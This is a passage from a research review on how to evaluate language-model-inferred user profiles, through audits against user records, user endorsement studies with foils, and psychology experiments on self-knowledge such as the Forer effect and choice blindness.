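| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 / 44 | 57 / 34 | 83 | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74 / 34 | 50 / 26 | 81 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66 / 35 | 46 / 33 | 77 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78 / 61 | 32 / 27 | 88 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 55 / 29 | 25 / 21 | 83 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58 / 45 | 25 / 27 | 85 | 57 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29 / 9 | 19 / 13 | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | too few usable answers | 0 / 0 | 0 | 48 |

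*GISTBench scores in %. "Match with survey" is the share of a model's inferred interests that matched interests users reported. Llama's figures for real users come from only 20 people.*

Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is missing interests rather than inventing them. The results for synthetic users fit this well, since precision was much higher than recall for every model with usable answers. But for real users, even DeepSeek-R1 reached a precision of only 57%, and three of the larger models scored between 25% and 32%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

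An interest can fail this check even when the user's record supports it, because the benchmark counts only the items that the model cited. For example, the model may cite two relevant videos and overlook ten others. Most failed interests lacked enough positive evidence, and at most 23% of any model's failures involved too much negative evidence. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B 200 items at a time instead of 50, it listed 49 interests instead of 109, and its precision rose from 74% to 89%.

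Even people found it difficult to decide what counts as evidence. Four annotators labelled 1,000 cited items as relevant or irrelevant to an interest, and all four agreed on 77% of them. They disagreed about loosely related content, such as a video on self-driving cars that a model had cited for an interest in electric vehicles. Agreement was higher in *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a recommendation system that shows people their inferred interests in plain language. Versions of its LLM judge agreed with human labels on 93% to 98% of 137 event-interest pairs.

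### Comparing the audit with users' own reports

Fostiropoulos and colleagues used the survey to test whether their scores were valid. For each model, they combined groundedness and specificity into one score and compared it with how well the interests the model inferred matched those users reported. The rank correlation across the eight models was 0.67. Because this correlation compares models rather than the 593 users, it doesn't show that a better-grounded profile of a given person fits that person better.

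Much of the correlation also comes from the two weakest models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which rank at the bottom on both measures. Among the other six, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.2 at most. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, came second of the six on groundedness and specificity but last on agreement with the survey. The audit can separate very poor models from capable ones, but there is little evidence that it can identify which capable model produces profiles that users would recognize.

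### Why an audit of Wikipedia editors found few errors

In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write profiles of Wikipedia editors from the pages where the editors describe themselves. One of the researchers compared 50 profiles, ten in each of five languages, with those pages. All 50 contained relevant information that the editor's page supported. The errors were small. For example, one profile gave a figure of 42 years instead of 45, and another treated the editor's username as someone else's.

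This contrasts sharply with MirageBench, but the model's task was much easier. It summarized pages on which people had written about themselves, and it skipped pages with no personal information. Its instructions were to use only what the page explicitly stated and to enter "unknown" for anything missing. MirageBench gave models three facts and told them to be "specific and personalized". The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal, because the same models made few incorrect claims from the same three facts when asked only to list what they could infer.

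The audits also used different standards. Fucci and colleagues assessed whole profiles and did not calculate the share of unsupported claims, so a profile with ten correct claims and one wrong number could still count as largely faithful to its source. The auditor was one of the researchers, and the audit did not use random pages or strangers' profiles as a baseline.

A second part of the audit is closer to inferring preferences from choices. The model read each editor's past comments, inferred eight traits, such as how the editor usually handles disagreement, and gave a reason for each. Most of the reasons cited specific comments. But the auditor checked whether each trait matched the model's stated reason, not whether it fitted the editor's comments as a whole. A quoted comment can show that an editor cited a policy in one argument, but not that they usually do.

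### What an audit leaves open

An unsupported claim may still be true. In GISTBench, only 25% of the categories that Qwen3-VL listed for real users passed on average, yet 57% of its inferred interests matched ones that users reported. The two measures are calculated differently, so the gap is not a count of true but unsupported interests, though it suggests that there were many. People have interests that barely show in what they watch on one site, and a model can guess some of them correctly. MirageBench's judge also compared claims with each persona's full list of attributes, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many unsupported claims were true.

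Rejecting such claims still makes sense if the aim is to learn what the record shows about a person. A model that predicts a modern apartment for every software engineer will sometimes be right without any evidence about this user's home.

Even a grounded profile may be of little use. Fucci and colleagues asked four models to write an editor's next comment in a discussion. Adding the editor's profile generally made the result slightly less similar to the real comment than providing no profile, while adding 5 to 20 of the editor's earlier comments made it more similar. The profiles covered things like occupations and hobbies, which may have little to do with how someone argues about an article.

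A grounded claim can also be false. In the running example, Profiles A (brevity), B (decisive advice) and C (clear layout) each have an unsupported share of zero, so all three pass the audit even if the person cares only about decisive advice. A stricter auditor would not help, because each profile fits all five of the person's choices.

Claims about why someone has a preference are especially hard to audit. A record of choices doesn't include the reasons for them, so a strict auditor would reject "wants short answers because they are always in a hurry", while a lenient one might accept it as common sense. MirageBench's judge and human annotator disagreed over similar cases. The annotator rejected 14 claims that the judge had accepted, all of which the judge had called reasonable inferences.

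## User studies that ask people whether a profile describes them

A record can support every claim in a profile even though the person described would reject some of them. The most direct way to find out is to ask that person. A profile that its subject accepts is endorsed, but how much this means depends on how researchers ask. They have used four designs, from the least to the most demanding:

- A person rates their own profile.
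- A person rates their own profile among foils, such as profiles of other people.
- A person picks out their own profile without knowing which one it is.
- A person goes through their own profile line by line and corrects it.

### Why a rating without foils means little

Suppose 80% of people accept the profile that a model wrote for them. To interpret this figure, we need to know how many of them would have accepted a stranger's profile. If only 20% would have, people are four times as likely to accept their own profile, and acceptance is good evidence that a profile contains something specific to them. If 75% would have, they are only 1.07 times as likely, and acceptance is almost no evidence of this. The second case is realistic because people tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as true of themselves in particular, which psychologists call the Forer effect.

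A survey of thousands of video viewers in the United States had this problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report it in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, which describes a Google system that writes short labels for people's interests and uses them to recommend videos. For each user, they grouped recently watched videos on similar topics, had a language model label each group, and showed the user three videos from one group. Users who remembered watching the videos then rated how closely the label summarized the videos' topic. Over 80% answered "very closely" or "extremely closely".

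The survey included no foil labels, so it can't show how many users would have given the same rating to a broader label or one from a neighbouring group. The question was also about the videos, not the user. Someone who watched three videos on bread-making for a school project could truthfully say that "home baking" summarizes those videos closely. The survey was therefore more like an audit, in which users check the label against their own record. A second question, about how interested users were in seeing more videos on the topic, was closer to measuring endorsement, and 71% expressed strong interest. But it had no foil either, and many people would presumably like to see videos on a popular topic whether or not they had already watched any.

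Wang and colleagues ran another survey that did include a comparison, showing users the model's labels alongside topics from an older method based on a knowledge graph, a database of known entities and how they are related. Of these users, 57% preferred the model's labels and 20% considered the two equally good, leaving 23% who preferred the older method. Because both sets of labels described the same user, the result suggests that the language model words people's interests better, but not that its labels fit that user better than they would fit someone else.

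The same caution applies to ratings of individual claims. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and infers things the person never stated, such as personality traits, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They considered 77% accurate and were neutral about 7%, so they rejected about 16%.

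The study included no inferences about strangers for comparison, and the 215 inferences were not a random sample. Each participant chose six that stood out to them, and the tool added six that it scored as especially sensitive. Participants could look up the messages behind each inference. This helps people catch mistakes, but it may also persuade them to accept a claim they would otherwise have doubted.

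### The Deezer study: rating profiles among foils

Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, included foils in a study of listeners at Deezer, a music-streaming company. They recruited 64 volunteers aged 22 to 48 and collected a year of each person's listening history. From each history they made four lists of 15 frequently played tracks, covering the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Three language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a one-paragraph profile from every list, so each participant had 12 profiles.

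Participants saw these 12 in random order with five profiles of other users. For each one, they answered the question "How well does the following description match your music taste?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Sguerra and colleagues then calculated, for each of a person's own profiles,

adjusted rating = rating of own profile − median rating of the five foils.

This corrects for some participants rating all profiles more generously than others do. A participant who gives their own profile a 6 and most foils a 5 has an adjusted rating of 1. A stricter participant who gives their own profile a 4 and most foils a 1 has an adjusted rating of 3, which is better evidence that the profile is specific to them.

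Participants rated their own profiles higher than the foils, so the profiles contained information about the individual. But random foils are easy to reject, since a metal fan can tell that a profile about Latin pop belongs to someone else even if their own profile contains little more than "likes metal". Foils from listeners with similar tastes would have tested whether the profiles captured finer differences. Participants may also have worked out which profiles were theirs, because 12 of the 17 were based on their own listening and probably resembled one another.

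The model that wrote the profile affected the ratings (p = 0.006), and Llama's profiles received the highest ratings. The effect was small, since the published test statistic implies that the model explained about 1% of the variation in ratings. The period covered by the listening history made no significant difference (p = 0.19). One likely reason is that the periods overlapped.

Style may account for some of Llama's advantage. Its profiles were the longest and often named artists and tracks, although the instructions discouraged this. Some participants said they liked seeing names they knew. Naming a favourite artist makes a profile easy to recognize, even if the profile doesn't explain why the person likes that artist. The statistical test also appears to include the foils, since its degrees of freedom correspond to 17 ratings per participant rather than 12. If so, part of the effect may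 reflect how people respond to a model's writing, regardless of whom the profile describes.

One participant's ratings show how much the writing of a profile can matter. The three models received the same 15 tracks, which included electronic music, Latin pop and recordings for sleep and relaxation. The participant gave Gemini's profile a 7 and the other two a 4. Only Gemini's profile suggested that this person used music to relax or as background.

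The ratings also varied by genre. Profiles with more rap received lower ratings for all three models, and those with more metal received higher ones. This pattern remained after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for differences between listeners in their usual mix of genres, their age and how specialized their taste was. They couldn't tell whether it came from the genre labels in Deezer's catalogue or from the models. Listeners with narrow tastes also gave higher ratings than those with broad ones, probably because 15 tracks represent a narrow taste better. The profiles can therefore describe some groups of people poorly even when the average rating is high.

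Sguerra and colleagues then used the profiles to recommend music. For each person, they mixed ten tracks the person had played, but which had not gone into the profile, with 1,000 the person had not played, and measured how well a recommender found the ten. Higher-rated profiles led to slightly better recommendations for Llama and Gemini, but not consistently for DeepSeek. Recommendations from Gemini's and DeepSeek's profiles improved when the profile covered a longer period, although the ratings hardly changed. The improvement may be partly because the test tracks came from the whole year.

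A profile that people like may therefore differ from one that works well. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that companies could write one profile to show users and another to generate recommendations. Users' approval would then be even less informative, because the recommender wouldn't use the profile they approved.

All the participants worked for Deezer and took part during paid working hours. They probably know more about genres than most listeners do, which may have helped them spot mistakes. They may also have been more interested in the technology, or more forgiving of it. It is hard to say which way this would bias the ratings, but the results may not hold for ordinary subscribers.

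### Comparing profiles with what people said they wanted

Foils can also be useful when the people described never see their profiles. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each statement was a strong match for the profile that SynthesizeMe inferred from the same person's choices, then repeated the comparison with a randomly chosen user's statement.

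For profiles written by Llama 3.3 70B, the judge found a match with the true user's statement in 56.1% of cases and with a random user's in 46% to 47%. The difference was statistically significant, so the profiles contained some information about the individual, but most of the matches would have occurred even with a random user's statement.

A correction for guessing, a method familiar from multiple-choice tests, gives a rough idea of how many profiles contained such information. Let p be the match rate for true users, g the rate for random users and s the share of profiles that match because of something specific to the person. Suppose that the judge accepts all of these specific matches, and that the remaining profiles match their own user only as often as they would match a stranger. Then

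p = s + (1 − s)g,

s = (p − g) / (1 − g) = (0.561 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) ≈ 18%.

This doesn't mean that the other 82% of profiles are false, since a true profile can still match many other people.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the judge never misses a specific match. If the judge recognized only 80% of them, the formula would become (p − g) / (0.8 − g), and the share would rise to about 29%. Profiles are also unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups, since many probably combine a few specific claims with some general ones.

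The results for the smaller models show that a match rate can be misleading without a comparison to random users. The rate for true users rose from 26.5% with Llama 3.2 3B to 50.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate for random users also rose by at least 19 percentage points, from below 26.5% to between 46% and 47%. Most of the increase for true users therefore came from profiles that matched more people in general. After the correction for guessing, only about 7% of the 8B model's profiles matched because of something specific to the user.

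Unlike people who rate their profiles, the participants wrote their statements before the profiles existed, so the profiles couldn't have influenced them. But a statement of one or two sentences leaves out most of what a person prefers, and a correct profile may describe a preference that the statement doesn't mention. People's statements may also be a poor guide to their choices, as Kirk and colleagues' weak correlations suggest. A mismatch could mean that the profile is wrong, the statement is incomplete or the judge made a mistake.

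### Picking out one's own profile

In a blind choice, the person sees their own profile next to a foil and says which one fits better. Someone who would accept both still has to pick one, so a generous rater can't inflate the result. Guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024) tested profiles with 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 at a school in Connecticut. Each pupil read four pairs of short science texts and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The texts in each pair covered the same content but differed in one aspect of style, such as whether they used imagery. GPT-4 then wrote one profile of the pupil's learning preferences based on the four choices and another that contradicted them. The pupils later saw both profiles, in random positions, and picked the one they thought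 described them better.

Fourteen of the 23 pupils (61%) picked the true profile, or about 22% after correcting for guessing. This isn't significantly better than chance (p = 0.405), but the study was too small to show whether pupils can do better than chance. At least 17 would have had to pick the true profile for significance at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 41% to 78%.

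An opposite profile is in some ways an ideal foil. It covers the same topics in the same style, so the pupils couldn't recognize their own profile by a familiar name, as the Deezer listeners could. But it should be easy to reject, since it is wrong about everything the true profile gets right.

The weak result may be due more to the choice history than to GPT-4. Each of the four pairs tested a different aspect of style, so every claim in the profile rested on a single choice. If pupils follow their real preferences 80% of the time, all four claims will be correct for only 41% of pupils. Some pupils may also have had no stable preference about imagery, or may not have known what helps them learn. The same pupils tended to prefer new texts that GPT-4 had rewritten to suit their profile, although this result also narrowly missed the 5% significance level (p = 0.059). A profile could therefore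 be somewhat useful even if the pupil it describes doesn't recognize it.

### Correcting a profile line by line

An overall rating doesn't show which claims in a profile are wrong. Someone might rate the profile "A busy engineer who wants short, decisive answers" 5 out of 7 because three of its four claims are right, or because all four are roughly right. Asking about each claim separately would distinguish these cases.

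In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), 20 employees of one organization reviewed profiles of how they communicate at work. A language model searched their meeting transcripts and group chats for examples of particular habits, then rated how well each statement in a standard questionnaire (for example, "I always have a lot to say") described them. Participants rated themselves on the same statements before seeing both sets of ratings side by side, with the larger disagreements highlighted. They could read the conversations behind each of the model's ratings and flag errors.

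Across 1,840 pairs of ratings, the model's ratings agreed moderately well with the participants' but were consistently too high on socially desirable traits. This is a particular problem for a test that asks people whether a profile describes them, because they may be reluctant to correct a flattering mistake.

Some participants also revised their ratings of themselves after reading the examples in the review. The model's ratings may have captured something they had missed, but people can also come to accept a mistaken account of their own behaviour. In choice blindness experiments, for instance, some people defend choices they never made. Agreement after a review is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between ratings that the person and the model made separately.

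Shang and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were useful. Each participant read ten workplace scenarios with three possible replies and judged how well each reply matched what they would say, without knowing how the model had produced it. One reply used the inferred profile, one used the participant's self-ratings, and one used no personal information. Overall, participants preferred the replies based on the inferred profile, though this varied considerably between people and scenarios. But only those replies also drew on excerpts from the participant's own conversations, and the excerpts alone might explain the advantage. The study also did not include a reply based on a colleague's profile for comparison.

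Line-by-line review needs foils too, because a person who accepts nine of ten claims may be reading carefully or may be accepting almost anything. Researchers could tell which by adding a few claims from other people's profiles. If the person accepted 90% of the claims from their own profile and 60% of the added ones, the correction for guessing would reduce the 90% to (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75%. Neither Shang and colleagues nor Monteiro and colleagues added such claims.

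### What people change in their profiles

People object to missing claims as well as false ones. In the Deezer study, one participant listened to a lot of reggae, but none of the profiles mentioned it. Another was disappointed not to see genres that they loved but rarely played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. Checking the profile against the listening history would not have revealed that omission. This participant also complained about genres that seemed to come from a single heavily played track or artist, and someone else complained about invented track names.

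Users of Google's video platform had similar complaints. Wang and colleagues sorted most of the errors into four types: the labels left out a main interest, relied on occasional viewing, included an interest the person no longer had, or repeated one another. A user would need to add a label to fix the first type and delete one to fix the others.

Some claims in a profile need to be qualified. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports on interviews with people who use AI companions, which are chatbots designed for ongoing personal conversation. One person, whose companion treated them as introverted in every situation although they were sometimes outgoing, said explicit corrections could help. Another wanted the companion to forget passing moods, or remember them for a week at most. In both cases, the companion applied a partly true claim too broadly or for too long.

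People may also want to delete claims that are true. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study considered 22 of the 215 inferences inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 accurate but uncomfortable. If they had deleted all 37, about 40% of the deletions would have removed claims they believed to be correct. Some participants wanted to keep such claims but restrict who could use them. One, for example, was uneasy about an accurate inference concerning legal records and gender identity. Counting every deletion as an error would therefore underestimate the profile's accuracy.

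A lack of corrections doesn't show approval either, because many users may never have read what was stored about them. ChatGPT lets users review, edit and delete its memories, but it creates most of them without a direct request. Dash searched the messages that led to the 2,050 memory entries for explicit instructions such as "remember" or "forget", and found them in only 84 cases (4%), from 25 of the 80 users. The search didn't cover changes that people made in the settings menu, so it doesn't measure how often they correct their memories.

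None of these studies tested whether a profile predicts a person's new choices better after that person has corrected it. Doing so would require held-out choices and forecasts from both versions:

gain from correction = acc(corrected profile) − acc(original profile).

Researchers would need to analyse deletions and additions separately. If forecasts improve after a person deletes a claim, the claim was probably misleading. If they improve after a person adds "I love reggae", the gain comes from information the model never had, and the original profile may have contained no false claims. Forecasts could also get worse after a correction, either because the person was mistaken about their own preferences or described the listener they would like to be.

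### Why obeying an edit doesn't validate the original

Several studies of editable profiles instead test whether a recommender changes its suggestions when somebody edits the profile. In POPI's notation, f infers the summary z, and g uses it to produce the answer. Editing z tests whether g responds to the new text, not whether the summary f produced was accurate. If someone changes "values brevity" to "values long answers" and the chatbot's answers get longer, the chatbot is following the profile, but it would have done so whichever description was true.

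Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, had language models write profiles from people's film and hotel reviews, and trained a recommender to predict ratings from these profiles. They then selected 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference for a particular feature, such as comedy, and had a model rewrite the profiles to say that the users liked it. Items with that feature became more common in the top ten recommendations for every feature tested. The users had not asked for these edits, so the recommendations changed in response to preferences that the researchers had made up.

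Ramos and colleagues had five master's students, rather than the users themselves, judge the quality of 50 of the original profiles from each collection. The students found about 90% of the film profiles and 87% of the hotel profiles relevant to the user, given that user's reviews. These judgements show that the profiles were plausible and broadly consistent with the reviews, but they can't show whether the users would have endorsed them.

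*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of edits, covering 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. For each of these 94 topics, the researchers edited ten users' profiles, once to request more such films and once to request fewer. At least one edit in each pair must have been wrong about what the user wanted, yet the recommendations generally shifted in the requested direction both times. The effects were small. The chance that a film on the topic would rank above one on another topic rose by about 5 percentage points after a request for more and fell by about 3 after a request for fewer.

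Zhou and colleagues also checked how the edits affected predictions of the next film each user actually watched. They expected accuracy to fall and described the edits as noise added to the profile. That is reasonable for simulated edits, but a genuine correction should improve the prediction.

A recommender can also fail to follow an edit for reasons unrelated to the original profile. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt Ramos and colleagues' system and changed a profile from a love of romantic comedies to a love of crime and mystery thrillers. Predicted ratings rose slightly for crime, action and romance films, with no significant difference between the genres. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%.

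Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to how the recommender was trained. Its training data covered only items that people had chosen to review, so it contained no films that didn't suit the user. The recommender could predict ratings fairly well by learning which users rated generously and which films were popular with reviewers, without matching the content of profiles to that of films. A user could therefore correct every error in their profile and still see almost the same recommendations.

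## Experiments on how well people know their own reasons

User studies treat the person described as the authority on whether a profile is right. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s and found that people accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and that they sometimes explain their own choices confidently but wrongly. How much these findings weaken a user's endorsement as evidence depends on what the profile claims and how firmly the user holds the preference in question.

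### Accepting a description that fits everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the classroom demonstration that gave the Forer effect its name. Thirty-nine psychology students filled in a questionnaire about their interests, including hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Forer had given them all the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

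The students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and the mean was 4.3. They then marked each of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average marked 10.2 (78%) as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Twelve accepted even the statement with the least agreement, that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

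Everyone got the same text, so these ratings couldn't reflect anything Forer had learned from the questionnaires. Yet all but one of the students rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a test of personality, including a student who had accepted only five of the statements. A company could make the same mistake by concluding from its users' approval that its method of inferring profiles works.

Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of specific statements, but the students were also misled when they judged the statements one by one. Their 78% is almost the same as the 77% in Monteiro and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, although many of the inferences in that study were more specific than Forer's statements.

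Forer's explanation is that people differ less in which traits they have than in how strongly they have them. The sketch described students as self-critical without comparing them with others, so almost anyone could agree. Many claims in inferred profiles have the same form. For example, "values concise answers" is true of most chatbot users to some degree. "Prefers shorter answers than most users do" is more informative, but the person described can't reliably confirm it because they don't know what other users choose, so checking it requires other people's choice histories.

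People are also more willing to accept favourable predictions about themselves. In an MIT thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) had 238 people answer questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, presented as coming from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones. Those who received favourable predictions rated them as significantly more valid and more personalized. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. This adds to the concern from Shang and colleagues' results that people may leave flattering errors uncorrected.

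The effect probably occurs outside experiments too. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 23,000 posts and comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu to study people who use chatbots for fortune-telling. Commenters who took a clear position were more often believers than sceptics, and they often called a reading accurate because it fitted their life story.

### Giving reasons that miss the real cause

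Forer's students judged general statements about their character, but many profiles also include claims about why someone made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know their own reasons.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

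In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some chosen to influence their later answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the intended answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

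Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, and wrong otherwise.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, tested this idea. Women read a long file on a job applicant and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. This let them compare each fact's actual effect on the judgements with the effect participants thought it had. A separate group of observers never saw the file and guessed how each fact would affect such judgements.

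| Judgement | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

*Correlations in Nisbett and Bellows' experiment.*

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where common sense gives good guidance, and inaccurate about the rest. In all four cases their reports closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

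This matters for profiles because a language model has learned the same common beliefs from text. If a model infers that someone chose an answer because it was clear, and the person agrees, both explanations may come from the common belief that people like clear answers. Their agreement would then add little evidence. A better test would have both the user and a stranger correct the profile after reading the same choices. If the user's corrections improved forecasts of the user's new choices no more than the stranger's did, the test would give no sign that the user had special insight.

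Each correlation in the table appears to be calculated from five averages, one per fact, so the low correlations are very imprecise. Averages also can't show whether an individual participant knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have been embarrassed to admit that position had mattered. A factor that tips a decision also may not be the most important one. The students who said that Tide was the best-known detergent may have been right that its fame mattered more than the word pair did. The studies therefore show that people can miss a real influence, but not that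 their stated reasons are generally false.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Studies like these reveal errors only by comparing groups. To catch individuals giving a false reason, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

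Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% when every form of detection was counted, including what people said in interviews afterwards. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid to say so. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

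Most participants then explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters, who didn't know which faces the experimenter had swapped, found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have been their original reasons. A person's detailed and confident explanation may therefore not be their real reason.

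*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with answers from AI systems, which makes it the closest match to the choices behind inferred profiles. Fifty paid annotators each compared 20 pairs of short answers. After half of these comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had selected, and they had to justify the choice. In four cases per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as their selection. The other answer was no longer visible.

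The annotators pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), leaving 91% undetected. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the undetected share is 86% to 94%. This is probably too narrow because it treats the swaps as independent, even though 11 people made all 18 detections.

The justifications give a more mixed picture than the 91% suggests. Language models sorted them by which answer they referred to, and Wu reports that all the initial classifications were checked manually:

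- In 42 cases (21%), the justification matched the swapped answer. One annotator praised an answer for giving a clear list of steps, although only the swapped answer contained such a list.
- In 69 cases (34.5%), it matched the answer the annotator had originally chosen, even though the annotator didn't report a swap.
- In 71 cases (35.5%), it was too vague to match either answer, as in "Good response. I like it".

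Of the 111 specific justifications given after undetected swaps, 62% matched the real choice. That share may be somewhat too high or too low, because a second review re-examined only the justifications first matched to the swapped answer, and moved 13 of them to other categories. A similar review of the other justifications might have moved some into the swapped-answer category. It would also help to know how often raters match a justification to the wrong answer when there has been no swap.

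Some annotators noticed swaps without reporting them. Nine who reported none during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or wanted to finish a paid task without complaining. But if a developer relies on users to correct their profiles, an error that users notice but don't report has much the same effect as one they miss.

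Many of these choices were probably close calls. The annotators agreed with the existing human verdicts on the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People more easily lose track of which answer they chose when the two seem about equally good. Wu also trained reward models on data with swapped labels and found that the models' usual accuracy score hardly changed at first, even as their learned preferences grew weaker.

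### Comparing what people say they want with how they rate answers

Choice blindness experiments depend on deception, so they don't show how far people's ordinary descriptions of their preferences differ from their behaviour. PRISM can be used to compare the two. Kirk and colleagues found weak correlations there between two kinds of self-report, while *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared the participants' survey answers with their ratings.

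The researchers used an indirect test. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, then simulated a change of taste by inverting the ratings of half the participants, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. After the inversion, the model should make its largest errors on people whose original preferences were strong and clear. If people who say they care about factuality also rate answers accordingly, the model's errors should be largest for those who say they care most.

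| Stated preference | Correlation with prediction error |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.18 |
| Fluency | 0.15 |
| Factuality | 0.13 |
| Diversity | 0.10 |
| Safety | 0.09 |
| Personalization | 0.01 |
| Creativity | 0.00 |
| Values | −0.07 |

*Rank correlations between the strength of PRISM participants' stated preferences and the model's errors after the simulated change, for 1,355 participants.*

The first five correlations are statistically significant but weak. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy take them as evidence that these preferences are grounded in behaviour, but even for helpfulness, the stated preference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how participants rank on prediction error. The correlations may be weak partly because most participants rated helpfulness, fluency and factuality as very important, which leaves few differences between people to detect.

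Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy suggest, based on the negative result for values, that people's answers to this question describe who they would like to be. That is possible, but the correlation is tiny. Its p-value of 0.007 would fall just short of significance at the 5% level after a standard correction for testing eight preferences, which requires a value below about 0.006.

The method is also too crude to settle what people really care about. The study used simple rules to score each answer on the eight qualities, for example by treating varied vocabulary as a sign of creativity, and hedging and citations as signs of factuality. Such rules can hardly measure whether an answer reflects a particular person's values. It is also unclear how the reported correlations used these scores, since they relate a person's survey answers to the model's overall error about that person. The results therefore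 don't show that people who say they value factual answers choose more factual ones.

The weak matches may not even reflect particular preferences. People whose survey answers were more extreme across all eight questions also had larger errors, with a correlation of 0.14. Some people may use the ends of any scale, in both the survey and their ratings of answers. That habit alone could produce several of the positive correlations in the table.

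### What a person's word can still settle

People seem to notice more changes to their answers when they hold firm views. In earlier choice blindness experiments on moral attitudes, which Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, compared with 13% for faces. The materials differed in other ways, so firmness may not be the only explanation. Many participants also still defended the opposite of what they had said. But the difference suggests that users are more likely to catch a profile's errors about their politics than about their preferred answer length. This is a problem for profile tests, because much of what a model can infer from choices between two acceptable answers is more like a preference about length than a political view.

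The justifications that still matched the original choice also suggest that people can retain some of their real reasons even when they miss a swap. In the face experiment, one participant claimed to have chosen a solemn-looking woman because she smiled, but only the face originally chosen was smiling. How researchers ask probably matters too. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might report more accurately if someone told them beforehand to pay attention to their thinking and then interrupted them in the middle of a decision. For chatbot users, that would mean asking for reasons while both answers are still on the screen, and before showing them a profile that suggests reasons.

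Philosophers also dispute what the classic experiments imply. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to tell us about. A shopper may know that they like sheer stockings without knowing why they picked the pair on the right, and the experiment tests only their explanation of the choice, such as "picked this pair because it was sheer".

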